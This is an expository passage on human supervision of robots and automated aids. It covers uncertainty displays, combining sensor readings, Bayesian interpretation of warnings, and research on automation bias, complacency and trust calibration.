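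Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting supervisors decide how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed display did. This may be because they don't know in advance which cases will need the extra detail.

### What an uncertainty display costs a driver

Most of these participants could give the display their full attention. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 people search for targets on a tablet while sitting in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph for 20 minutes. Fog at times cut visibility to as little as about 90 m. For one group, a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel showed the system's uncertainty, from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, and the screen flashed red whenever the rate increased.

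At the end, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and alerted the driver to take over, with 7 seconds left before a collision. Another vehicle was passing on the right. The researchers measured the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the car came, in seconds, to hitting something if it had kept its current speed and course.

| Measure | With heartbeat display | Without |
|---|---|---|
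| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first response | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Drivers with the display reacted about as fast as those without it (the difference was not statistically significant) but made a safer and smoother manoeuvre, probably because they already knew more about the traffic. They had answered more questions about it correctly when the researchers paused the simulation halfway through. In fog, they looked at the road more, solved fewer search tasks and reported less trust in the system. Drivers without the display did not adjust in this way, although they could have seen the fog by looking up.

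But drivers with the display solved fewer search tasks, even in clear conditions. They kept checking whether the heartbeat had changed, and spent about 12% of the time before the takeover looking at it. They also reported more effort, the only workload rating that differed significantly. Several of the display's benefits therefore came from taking attention away from the other task. That is acceptable if the other task is a game on a tablet, but less so if it is supervising another robot.

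The test also favored the display, because its warning was correct and well timed. The only failure came after the heartbeat had been at its maximum for 40 seconds. A car can also fail when its computed uncertainty is low, and a driver who has learned to relax at 50 beats per minute might then do worse than one without a display. Kunze and colleagues could not test this because every driver had the same scenario.

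### Vibration as an alternative to looking

Vibration can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. In *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), 14 people drove a simulated car while wearing a belt with 16 small motors. A steady vibration on one side showed the direction of a nearby vehicle and grew stronger as the time to collision fell. When the system could determine that a vehicle was coming but not which lane it was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions.

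In the most demanding scenarios, drivers could see only about 33 m through fog. Driessen compared three versions of the belt by the minimum time to collision with slow vehicles ahead:

| Belt signal | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the system knew the lane | 1.24 s |
| Early sweeping signal, lane uncertain | 2.59 s |
| Early steady signal, lane known | 3.9 s |

An early but vague warning was much safer than a precise one that came late. It was less safe than an early, precise warning, and drivers rated it as more work, so showing uncertainty is no substitute for better sensors. In rain, when drivers could see well and only the system was uncertain, they on average rated the signal as neither useful nor useless.

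One driver could never tell whether the belt's sweeping vibration was meant to convey uncertainty or was just impossible to interpret. Another found the signal very intuitive. A third said they would like such a belt but would probably be tempted to drive faster, which could reduce its safety benefit.

### How much to show

The commander can't tell whether a display is worth checking until she has checked it. If the chance of a timely arrival falls from 77% to 75%, she will probably do nothing differently and will have lost time she could have spent on the other robots. If it falls to 40%, she may need to send a replacement at once. A designer could keep the percentage display small and steady, put the reasons and the full distribution one step away, and use a sound or vibration only when the chance falls below a level she has chosen. But she will learn to ignore an alert that goes off too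 often, and the evidence on adjustable displays gives little assurance that she will open the details when she needs them.

Driessen raises another problem, for drivers, with saving attention by staying silent. If a system warns only when it classifies the driver as needing to know, silence can mean that it has detected no danger, or that it has detected one but classified the driver as already aware of it. A commander who hears nothing about robot 2 would face the same doubt, and the robot's radio might also have failed. Her screen therefore needs at least a small permanent sign that new measurements are still updating the forecast, even when the forecast gives her no reason to act.

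## What a careful supervisor should conclude from a report

A commander who has read her display correctly still has to decide how much of it to believe. Two readings may disagree, or a warning that was false last time may sound again, and she must either act or leave the robot alone. Probability theory sets a standard for these judgements. Hardly anyone could apply it in full on the spot, but designers can aim for it and researchers can use it to measure how far people fall short.

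### Combining two readings

Suppose a robot's satellite receiver puts it 100 m from a gate, with a standard deviation of 5 m, and its wheel count puts it 112 m away, with a standard deviation of 10 m. If the two errors are independent, each reading should have a weight proportional to one over its squared standard deviation. That is 1/25 against 1/100, or 4 to 1:

best estimate = (4 × 100 + 1 × 112) / 5 = 102.4 m,

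standard deviation = 1 / √(1/25 + 1/100) = 4.5 m.

The wheel count is the poorer instrument, but it still improves the estimate a little.

The errors may not be independent, for example because the software uses satellite positions to correct the wheel count. Nisius (2020), in *BLUE*, describes software that physicists use to combine such measurements. If *σ*₁ is the smaller standard deviation, *σ*₂ the larger and *ρ* the correlation between the errors, the less precise reading should have the weight

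*w* = (*σ*₁² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂),

and the other reading gets the rest. For the two distances to the gate, this gives:

| Correlation | Weight of the wheel count | Best estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 102.4 m | 4.5 m |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100 m | 5.0 m |
| 0.8 | −33% | 96 m | 4.5 m |

When the correlation equals the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 5/10, the second reading adds nothing. Above that value its weight becomes negative, and the best estimate lies outside the range between the two readings. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, both errors are usually in the same direction and the wheel count's error is usually the larger, so if the wheel count reads higher than the satellite, both are probably too high. A commander rarely knows the correlation well enough to use such an estimate. *Combining parameter values or p-values*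 (2017) cautions that it is very sensitive to the exact uncertainties and correlations, and that combining the readings may not be sensible at all.

She is more likely to assume independence without noticing. If the true correlation is 0.5 and she combines the readings 4 to 1 anyway, she will believe her estimate has a standard deviation of 4.5 m when it is actually 5.3 m, which is worse than the satellite reading alone.

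Engineers have a cautious method for unknown correlations, called covariance intersection. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains that it refuses to claim any gain in precision that depends on independence. For a single number such as this distance, the method comes down to using the more precise reading and ignoring the other. The commander would take 100 m with a standard deviation of 5 m, and even if the errors turned out to be independent, she would have given up only half a metre of precision. (The method has more to offer in two dimensions, where one source may be better from north to south and the other from east to west.)

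All of this assumes that both instruments are working. The readings differ by 12 m, which is not unusual, since with independent errors the difference has a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) = 11.2 m. If the wheel count read 150 m, the difference would be about 4.5 standard deviations. The same formula would give a combined estimate of 110 m, still with a standard deviation of 4.5 m, although neither instrument supports that position. In that case, the commander should look for a fault before she combines the readings. Nisius gives physicists much the same advice about a measurement that doesn't fit the others.

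### When agreement is weak evidence

Correlation matters for yes-or-no reports too. Suppose the commander thinks a gate is equally likely to be open or shut, and each of her robots is right about gates 80% of the time. One report of "open" makes the odds 4 to 1 that the gate is open. Three independent reports of "open" make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If all three robots looked the gate up on the same map, their reports count as one, and the probability is still 80%.

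People seem prone to treating agreement between sources as independent confirmation even when the sources overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect. In its model, a person who neglects correlation overestimates how much new information the machine's report contains and counts the shared information twice. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper about combining the output of many AI agents, cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people systematically double-counted information from a common source.

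Machines can understate their uncertainty by passing the same estimate back and forth. Suppose one robot estimates the position of a gate with a standard deviation of 10 m and sends the estimate to a second robot, which sends it back. If the first robot's software treats the returned estimate as new information, it will halve the variance (the square of the standard deviation). After three such rounds, the stated standard deviation will drop from 10 m to 3.5 m without any new measurement.

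Two figures from one robot seldom have wholly separate origins. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's software as a network of components that use one another's output as well as sensor data. A commander who wants a second opinion should therefore look for a source that would fail for a different reason, even if it is less precise. Nisius recommends this to physicists. In the gate example, a wheel count with a standard deviation of 10 m and errors that have a correlation of 0.5 with the satellite's adds nothing to the satellite reading. An instrument with a standard deviation of 15 m but independent errors would reduce the combined standard deviation from 5.0 to 4.7 m.

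### What a warning means

Suppose a warning light comes on for 90% of journeys with a robot fault and 10% of normal journeys, and faults occur on 2% of journeys. In 1,000 journeys, the light would come on for 18 of the 20 with faults and 98 of the 980 without. Only 18 of the 116 warnings, about 16%, would be true.

Many people would expect something closer to 90%, because they confuse the share of faults that cause a warning with the share of warnings that come from a fault. Bayes' theorem connects the two. In its simplest form it multiplies odds:

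odds of a fault after the warning = odds before × (90% / 10%) = (2/98) × 9 = 9/49,

which is again about 15%. The warning has made a fault roughly eight times as likely as before, so it does carry information. Silence carries some as well. Only 2 of the 884 journeys without a warning have a fault, or 0.2%.

A designer who wants more of the warnings to be true gains little by catching more faults:

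| Warning system | True warnings |
|---|---|
| As described | 16% |
| Catches every fault | 17% |
| Sounds in 1% of normal cases instead of 10% | 65% |
| As described, but faults occur on 20% of journeys | 69% |

The last line could describe the same robots in a wet week, when a commander who had learned that most warnings are false would be wrong to keep believing it. A second warning, from an independent system with the same error rates, would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the probability from 15% to 62%. If both systems read the same sensor, the second warning would add much less.

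### Accepting, overriding or checking

A probability of 15% doesn't tell the commander whether to act, because that depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a report is right, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong report and *K* the loss from overriding a right one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. On average, accepting costs (1 − *p*)*L* and overriding costs *pK*. Accepting is better when

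*p* > *L* / (*L* + *K*).

Take *L* = 90 and *K* = 10, perhaps because a robot that never arrives leaves people without medicine, while an unnecessary replacement wastes some fuel. The threshold is then 90%. For a report with a 95% chance of being right, her expected loss is 4.5 units if she accepts it and 9.5 if she overrides it, so she should accept it.

She could also check first. A perfect check would remove the average loss of 4.5 units, so it is worth up to that much in time and attention. In general its value is the smaller of the two average losses:

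| Chance that the report is right | Loss if accepted | Loss if overridden | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Checking a report is most valuable when the reported probability is near the threshold for overriding the system, because the choice between accepting and overriding is closest there. A report of 50% is the most doubtful, but checking it is less valuable because the commander already has good reason to override.

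Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a camera picture casts doubt on 90% of wrong reports but also on 10% of right ones. If a report has a 95% chance of being right, the commander would override it when the picture casts doubt on it and accept it otherwise. This would cut her average loss from 4.5 to 1.4 units, so the check is worth 3.1 units. If the report has a 99% chance of being right, the same check is worth nothing, because even when the picture casts doubt on the report, it would still be right 92% of the time and she should accept it. Asking the robot to send its number again from the same data is also worth nothing.

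With these losses, she should also override the robot whenever the warning light comes on, even though most warnings are false. After a warning, the robot's report of normal running has about an 84% chance of being right, which is below the 90% threshold. She loses 14 units on average if she ignores the warning and 8.4 if she overrides the robot.

If the commander has evidence of her own, such as a symbol that hasn't moved for a while, a warning should change how strong that evidence must be before she overrides. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) set this out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of telling real signals from noise. With no warning system fitted, she should override if her evidence is more than (98/2) × (10/90) = 5.4 times as likely with a fault as without one. After a warning, this threshold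 falls to a ninth, 0.6, so she should override unless her own evidence points at least mildly towards a healthy robot. If the system is fitted but gives no warning, the threshold rises to 49. The size of these shifts depends only on the quality of the warning system, not on the losses or her own skill.

### How well people combine an aid's advice with their own

Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell two conditions apart by *d′* (d-prime). This is the distance between the average evidence in one condition and in the other, counted in standard deviations. If both conditions are equally common and the observer favours neither, a *d′* of 1 means 69% correct answers, 2 means 84% and 3 means 93%. The best possible combination of two independent observers has

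*d′* = √(*d′*₁² + *d′*₂²).

A machine that answers only yes or no throws some information away, so a person working with one can't quite reach that figure. Converted to accuracy, the limits that Meyer and Kuchar calculate are modest:

| Person alone | Aid alone | Best possible together |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 60% | 71% |
| 69% | 69% | 74% |
| 69% | 84% | 85% |

A person and an automated aid gain most from working together when they are about equally good. When they are unequal, a small error in weighting them wipes out the gain. A person who trusts a poor aid too much can do worse than she would alone, and one who trusts a good aid too little will do worse than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar also review many experiments in which people moved their threshold in the right direction after a cue but not far enough, which researchers call "sluggish beta".

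Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much this hurts performance. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with a true split of about 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. After every answer, the screen showed whether it was correct.

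Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have done better to copy the aid without looking at the images, and perfectly combining their own judgments with the aid's would have given about 96%.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with what various strategies would have achieved. Over all three experiments, the aid had raised *d′* by 0.54.

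| Strategy | *d′* compared with what people achieved |
|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence with the best weights | 1.00 higher |
| Average both with equal weights | 0.92 higher |
| Make the best use of a yes-or-no answer | 0.69 higher |
| Let the better of the two decide | 0.29 higher |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of images | 0.11 higher |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 0.27 lower |

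People probably weren't following any of these strategies. Their answers best fitted sluggish adjustment, in which they shifted their threshold after the aid's answer by about half as much as they should have. Another explanation, that each person deferred to the aid at their own fixed rate, fitted about equally well, but Bartlett and McCarley thought it less plausible because those rates would have had to be spread evenly from never to always. Neither awarding and deducting points for each answer nor a rating of how strong the aid's evidence was made a clear difference.

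The finding has held up in other tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* repeated it with security images, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people comparing faces came closest to the least efficient strategies. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time helped, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), with 127 participants, found the largest shortfall when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest, which is when help would be most useful.

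Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied speed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Their participants sorted shapes into two categories, sometimes with an aid, and even correct advice did not change how efficiently they decided.

This may be partly because people want to do some of the work themselves. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests that they see the aid as a team-mate, following some of its advice and adding some judgements of their own, which usually gives the advice too much or too little weight. The problem seems to be worse with a machine than with another person. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people did with an aid.

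These experiments probably apply better to a pilot who can feel how the aircraft responds than to a commander who sees only numbers. Participants could see the image themselves, and its errors were independent of the aid's by design. A commander often has no image, and if she has no other evidence to weigh against a report, she should act on its stated probability. Most participants were students who made hundreds of quick judgements with little at stake. But they knew exactly how reliable the aid was and got feedback every few seconds, advantages few supervisors have, and they still missed much of the aid's benefit.

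### When pilots checked a recommended airport

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a NASA study by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, shows in more detail how people check a system's recommendations. Twelve airline pilots each acted as a ground operator who had to find new landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flying experience. In each of six scenarios, a program recommended an airport and runway for every aircraft.

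In two scenarios, the pilots saw only the recommendation. In two others, they also saw the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 55%. In the remaining two, they saw the reasons for the recommendation as well. For half the aircraft, the chance at the best airport was at least 80%, and for the other half it was only 40% to 65%.

The researchers recorded whether pilots verified the recommendation by opening the airport's weather broadcast or approach charts, and whether they explored other airports.

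| | No probability shown | Probability shown, 80% or more | Probability shown, 40% to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified the recommendation | 61–65% | 28–34% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports | 73–74% | 37–38% | 76–78% |

Pilots who saw a probability verified the recommendation significantly less often. Adding the reasons did not further change how often they verified it. When the probability was low, they still verified less than without a probability, but explored just as much.

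The pilots' exploring makes sense given how much they could gain from checking other airports. If the recommended airport offers a 95% chance, another can improve on it by at most 5 percentage points, compared with 45 points if it offers 55%. In the study, the search was futile because no better airport existed by the program's own calculation, but the pilots had no way to know that.

The drop in verification is harder to justify. The program computed its percentage from the same weather and runway data that the pilots stopped looking at, so a high percentage is no evidence that the data were right. Checking less was reasonable only if the pilots had reason to think the percentages were well calibrated. The study can't show whether they skipped checks that mattered, because none of the recommendations in it were wrong by the program's own criteria and it did not score the pilots' final choices.

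The abstract also overstates two results. It says that pilots verified more when the risk was high and agreed with the program more often when it gave explanations, but neither effect was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 12 participants. Pilots did agree significantly less often with the riskier recommendations.

### Doing the calculation in advance

One objection to this standard is that a commander with three robots and a few seconds can't work through any of it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants only had to name a colour. To follow the ideal strategy, Bartlett and McCarley write, they would have needed to know how reliable their own impressions were, how the aid's evidence varied and which of the two was better, and then calculate a weighted average for every image. A commander would also have to quantify the harm from a late delivery.

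But much of this work can be done in advance. Mission planners can discuss the possible losses and set the threshold. Engineers can calculate from the records that about one in six warnings is a real fault, and display that figure on the screen. Software can track which readings share a map or a clock and avoid counting them twice.

Time pressure itself fits into the calculation as a higher price for checking. With losses of 90 and 10 and a nearly perfect check, the commander's instructions could look like this:

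| Action | If a check costs 3 units | If a check costs 8 units |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | above 97% | above 91% |
| Check | 30% to 97% | 80% to 91% |
| Override | below 30% | below 80% |

Once a check costs more than 9 units, she should never make one, and should accept or override at the threshold of 90%.

Rough rules also work surprisingly well. In the dot experiments, participants would have done almost as well by giving the aid and their own eyes equal weight as by using the ideal weights. They could also have simply followed the aid when its evidence rating was high and trusted their own eyes otherwise. Bartlett and McCarley therefore doubt that the arithmetic held people back, and suspect that participants ignored the ratings to save effort.

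That suspicion limits what a better display can do. Bartlett and McCarley found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* that changing the form of an aid's advice did not change how much people depended on it. A display that combines the inputs and shows the result is more likely to help than one that presents the inputs more clearly, but people still have to use it. In a study that Zhang and colleagues review, an aid reduced some of the effects of time pressure, but people working with the aid still did worse than the aid alone.

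It may be better to let the machine make some decisions. Meyer and Kuchar point out that adding a person to a very sensitive system can lower its performance. The case for keeping the commander is strongest when she has information that the robot lacks, such as the rain in the valley. Under a good procedure, she would enter that information and the software would recompute the probability, so she wouldn't have to guess how much to subtract from a displayed 95%.

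Figures prepared in advance also go out of date. Suppose a warning is labelled as having a one in six chance of being real. If wet ground then raises the share of journeys with a fault from 2% to 20%, the true chance will be more than four times the labelled one. Someone has to recompute such labels when conditions change.

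## How supervisors learn to trust a report, and how that goes wrong

Many supervisors aren't told how often a forecast or a warning is right, so they have to learn it by comparing what the machine reported with what happened. Experiments show that people can do this within a few minutes if the machine errs often and they see every error immediately, but both conditions are rare in the field.

### Learning what a confidence score means

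In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked whether people can learn to correct for an AI system that misstates its confidence. Each of their 200 online participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, the screen showed which colour the AI had picked as the more numerous and how confident it was, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw whether their judgement was correct. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

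The researchers generated the scores themselves and made the AI right half the time. They split the participants into four groups, each with a different pattern of confidence:

| Pattern | When the AI was probably right | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
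| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern from the start could have scored 97%.

To explain the improvement, Li and Steyvers model what each participant believes. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the participant's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

ln[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × ln[*c* / (1 − *c*)].

Both sides of the equation are in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is zero. The baseline *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI, and the slope *w* is how strongly she responds to its reported confidence. A person with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 believes every score exactly as reported. On average, participants began with a baseline of about 0.6, so they expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence.

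After each trial, the model compares *v* with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and moves both numbers by a fraction of the error:

new *b* = *b* + *α*_b (*g* − *v*),

new *w* = *w* + *α*_w (*g* − *v*) × ln[*c* / (1 − *c*)].

The fractions *α*_b and *α*_w are learning rates, and they can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

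Take a participant in the overconfident group with *b* and *w* both at 0.6. The AI reports 90%, which is 2.20 in log-odds, so her estimate is 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.92, or 87%. The AI turns out to be wrong, so the error is −0.87. After wrong answers, this group's average learning rates were 0.46 for the baseline and 0.05 for the slope:

new *b* = 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.20,

new *w* = 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.20 = 0.50.

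The next time the AI reports 90%, she will put its chance of being right at 79%. The same error also lowers her estimate for a 50% report from 65% to 55%.

The slope also rose, mainly on trials where the AI was confident and right, so she did not simply come to distrust the AI. By the end, the overconfident group had learned to discount the AI's less confident reports and believe its more confident ones. The group had an average baseline of −1.9 and a slope of nearly 3. With that baseline and a slope of 2.8, a person would give a 60% report a 32% chance of being right and a 90% report a 99% chance.

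The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants never learned it, meaning they still got no more than 60% right over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Most people expect a higher score to mean a better answer, and these participants gave up that belief without adopting the opposite one. Their slope ended near zero, so they treated all scores alike. A commander could face a similar problem if one of her robots reports "confidence" from 0 to 100 and another, from a different maker, reports "risk" on the same scale. Software can convert one scale into the other, so it would be unwise to rely on practice to solve the problem.

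### Why supervisors in the field learn less

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would probably make learning harder. A commander finds out whether a 12-minute forecast was right only after the journey, when she may be attending to another robot. If she doubts robot 2 and sends a replacement, she never learns whether robot 2 would have arrived in time. Because she gets feedback mostly on reports she accepted, she can go on distrusting accurate reports indefinitely, whereas if she trusts inaccurate ones, a robot will eventually arrive late and show her the mistake.

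Errors are also rarer in the field. The participants saw the AI err about 25 times in nine minutes. A supervisor who receives 50 reports from a robot that is right 95% of the time can expect two or three errors, and has an 8% chance of receiving none.

People also seem to learn too little from each result. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people make 30 decisions each about whether to rely on a simulated AI. The AI checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. Participants changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but by roughly half as much as they should have under Bayes' theorem. For example, suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief about as firmly as if she had seen it get 7 of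 10 answers right. If it then gets 4 of the next 10 right, she should lower her estimate to 11 in 20, or 55%. At half the proper rate, she would lower it only to about 62%.

They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A participant who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, since the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. But participants didn't know that, and a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence about its performance on another. After months of good position reports from a robot, a commander may become too confident in the arrival times it reports.

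### What makes trust fall

Muir and Moray found roughly the reverse of this carry-over in two experiments where operators supervised a simulated industrial process and could leave functions to the automation or control them by hand. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components.

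This is partly reasonable, because functions of one component may share a fault. A commander who sees a robot's symbol jump about on the map has reason to doubt its estimated arrival time too, because the software calculates that time from the robot's position. A fault in the robot's camera would give her much less reason to doubt it. Operators in these experiments used automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. Once an operator has taken over, she can't see whether the automation would have coped.

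How much trust a failure costs seems to depend on what the machine failed at. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 39 students supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves, and used the data from 33 of them. The robot succeeded on 97% of easy attempts and on 75% of hard ones, where obstacles blocked the arm's direct path. The supervisor could let it try or take over with a joystick. The researchers fitted a model in which trust is either high or low and shows itself only through what the supervisor does. It gave these probabilities:

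| Change in trust | Easy attempt | Hard attempt |
|---|---|---|
| From high to low after a failure | 71% | 33% |
| From low to high after a success | 0% | 64% |

Failure at something easy reduced trust the most, and only success at something hard restored it. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 19 percentage points for the 71% and 27 for the 64%, because failures and low trust were both uncommon. Low trust also appears to have lowered scores. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, and taking over earned nothing, so letting the robot try a hard object gained 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Yet supervisors with low trust took over on 57% of hard attempts, compared with 6% for those with high trust. Unless the low-trust supervisors could see that a particular attempt was about to fail, they relied on the robot too little.

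In a second experiment, the robot asked for help with hard objects whenever the model estimated that trust was low. The median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked, and trust ratings were also higher. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that this is because people see a robot that asks for help as cautious. The first experiment gives little support for that explanation, since the estimated chance that a request restores trust was only 13%, with a standard error of 17 points. The gain may have come mostly from avoiding interruptions.

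Trust can fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) told 100 online participants that they would work with a partner, described as an AI, a robot or a person, to identify emotions in photographs of faces. Before each question, the partner announced how long it would need, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant chose which of them should answer. The partner was fictitious, its waiting times were random, and participants never saw its answers. They still trusted the partner less and chose it less often as the wait grew longer.

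An increase of one standard deviation in waiting time went with a fall of 0.73 standard deviations in trust and 0.72 in reliance. With a physical robot and 17 students, the falls were 0.26 and 0.39. These figures are based on group averages, which hide individual differences and make the relation look stronger than it would be for any one person. Impatience may explain why people chose not to wait 20 seconds, but it doesn't explain why they also rated the slow partner as less trustworthy. A slower robot could deserve more trust, because software that simulates a journey 10,000 times before giving a forecast will take longer than software that divides distance by speed, and its forecast will usually be better.

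### Missing what the machine misses, and following it when it is wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In a commission error, she follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students who did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges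 and the map were always right.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is calculated from the other figures in its column.) The aid helped on balance. It led the students to about 11 correct responses they wouldn't have given without it, and to about 6 errors they would have avoided. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

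Several obvious remedies failed. In a second study, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, neither a second person to help with monitoring nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction affected either kind of error. Students whose training required them to verify every instruction still followed 3.3 of the 6 wrong ones, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced this to 2.6 but had no effect on omissions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in a journal article on two-person crews.

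Trained pilots make these errors too, not just students in a laboratory with little to lose. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false message on the cockpit's alerting display. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. In a separate study, 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed conditions shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who had paper checklists.

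Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. These false memories make it harder to learn from the error, because a pilot who believes she checked has no reason to check more carefully next time.

### Monitoring less after long success

Researchers use the word complacency for poor monitoring of a machine that has worked well for a long time. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. This can lead people to miss events, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce them. The students could have caught every one by watching the gauges and the map.

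The aid announced 94% of events, but the students believed on average that it announced only 81%, so a belief that it was perfect doesn't explain why they stopped watching. Their low opinion of it apparently did less to keep them watching than one might expect. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Some decline in monitoring makes sense. Suppose a commander starts with no view of a robot's reliability and then sees *n* reports in a row turn out right. By a standard formula, she should estimate the chance that the next one is wrong as 1/(*n* + 2). If accepting a wrong report would be 90 times as bad for her as the effort of a perfect check, checking is worthwhile until 90/(*n* + 2) falls to 1, which happens after 88 correct reports.

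That calculation assumes the robot will stay as reliable as it has been. Checks also reveal when it has changed. If she checks one report in 20 at random, and mud then makes half the reports wrong, she will receive about 40 reports on average before a check finds a wrong one. If she checks one in five, she will receive about 10. A supervisor who checks less and less as good reports accumulate will have almost stopped by the time something changes.

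### Warnings that people stop believing

False alarms, by contrast, reduce trust. *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather* (Bliss, Fallon and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier experiments in which people came to mistrust alarms that were often false, and then responded more slowly and less accurately.

The model from the dot experiment suggests why an on-off alarm is especially vulnerable to losing people's trust. People can react to errors in a graded score by lowering their general trust and raising their sensitivity, so they still believe the strongest reports. An on-off alarm has no strongest report, so every false alarm lowers trust in all the later ones. Suppose the commander at first believes that 65% of warnings are real, and learns from each false one as fast as the overconfident group learned from a wrong answer. Five false warnings in a row would lower that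 figure to 36%, and ten to 22%. About 16% of the warnings from the light in the earlier example are real, so there is nearly a one in five chance that its first ten will all be false.

By then her belief is fairly accurate, but she would be wrong to conclude that she can ignore a warning with a 22% chance of being real. If a missed fault does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary override, she should still act on the warning. And if wet ground later makes most warnings real, a commander who has stopped checking them will have no way to notice.

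### When two sources disagree

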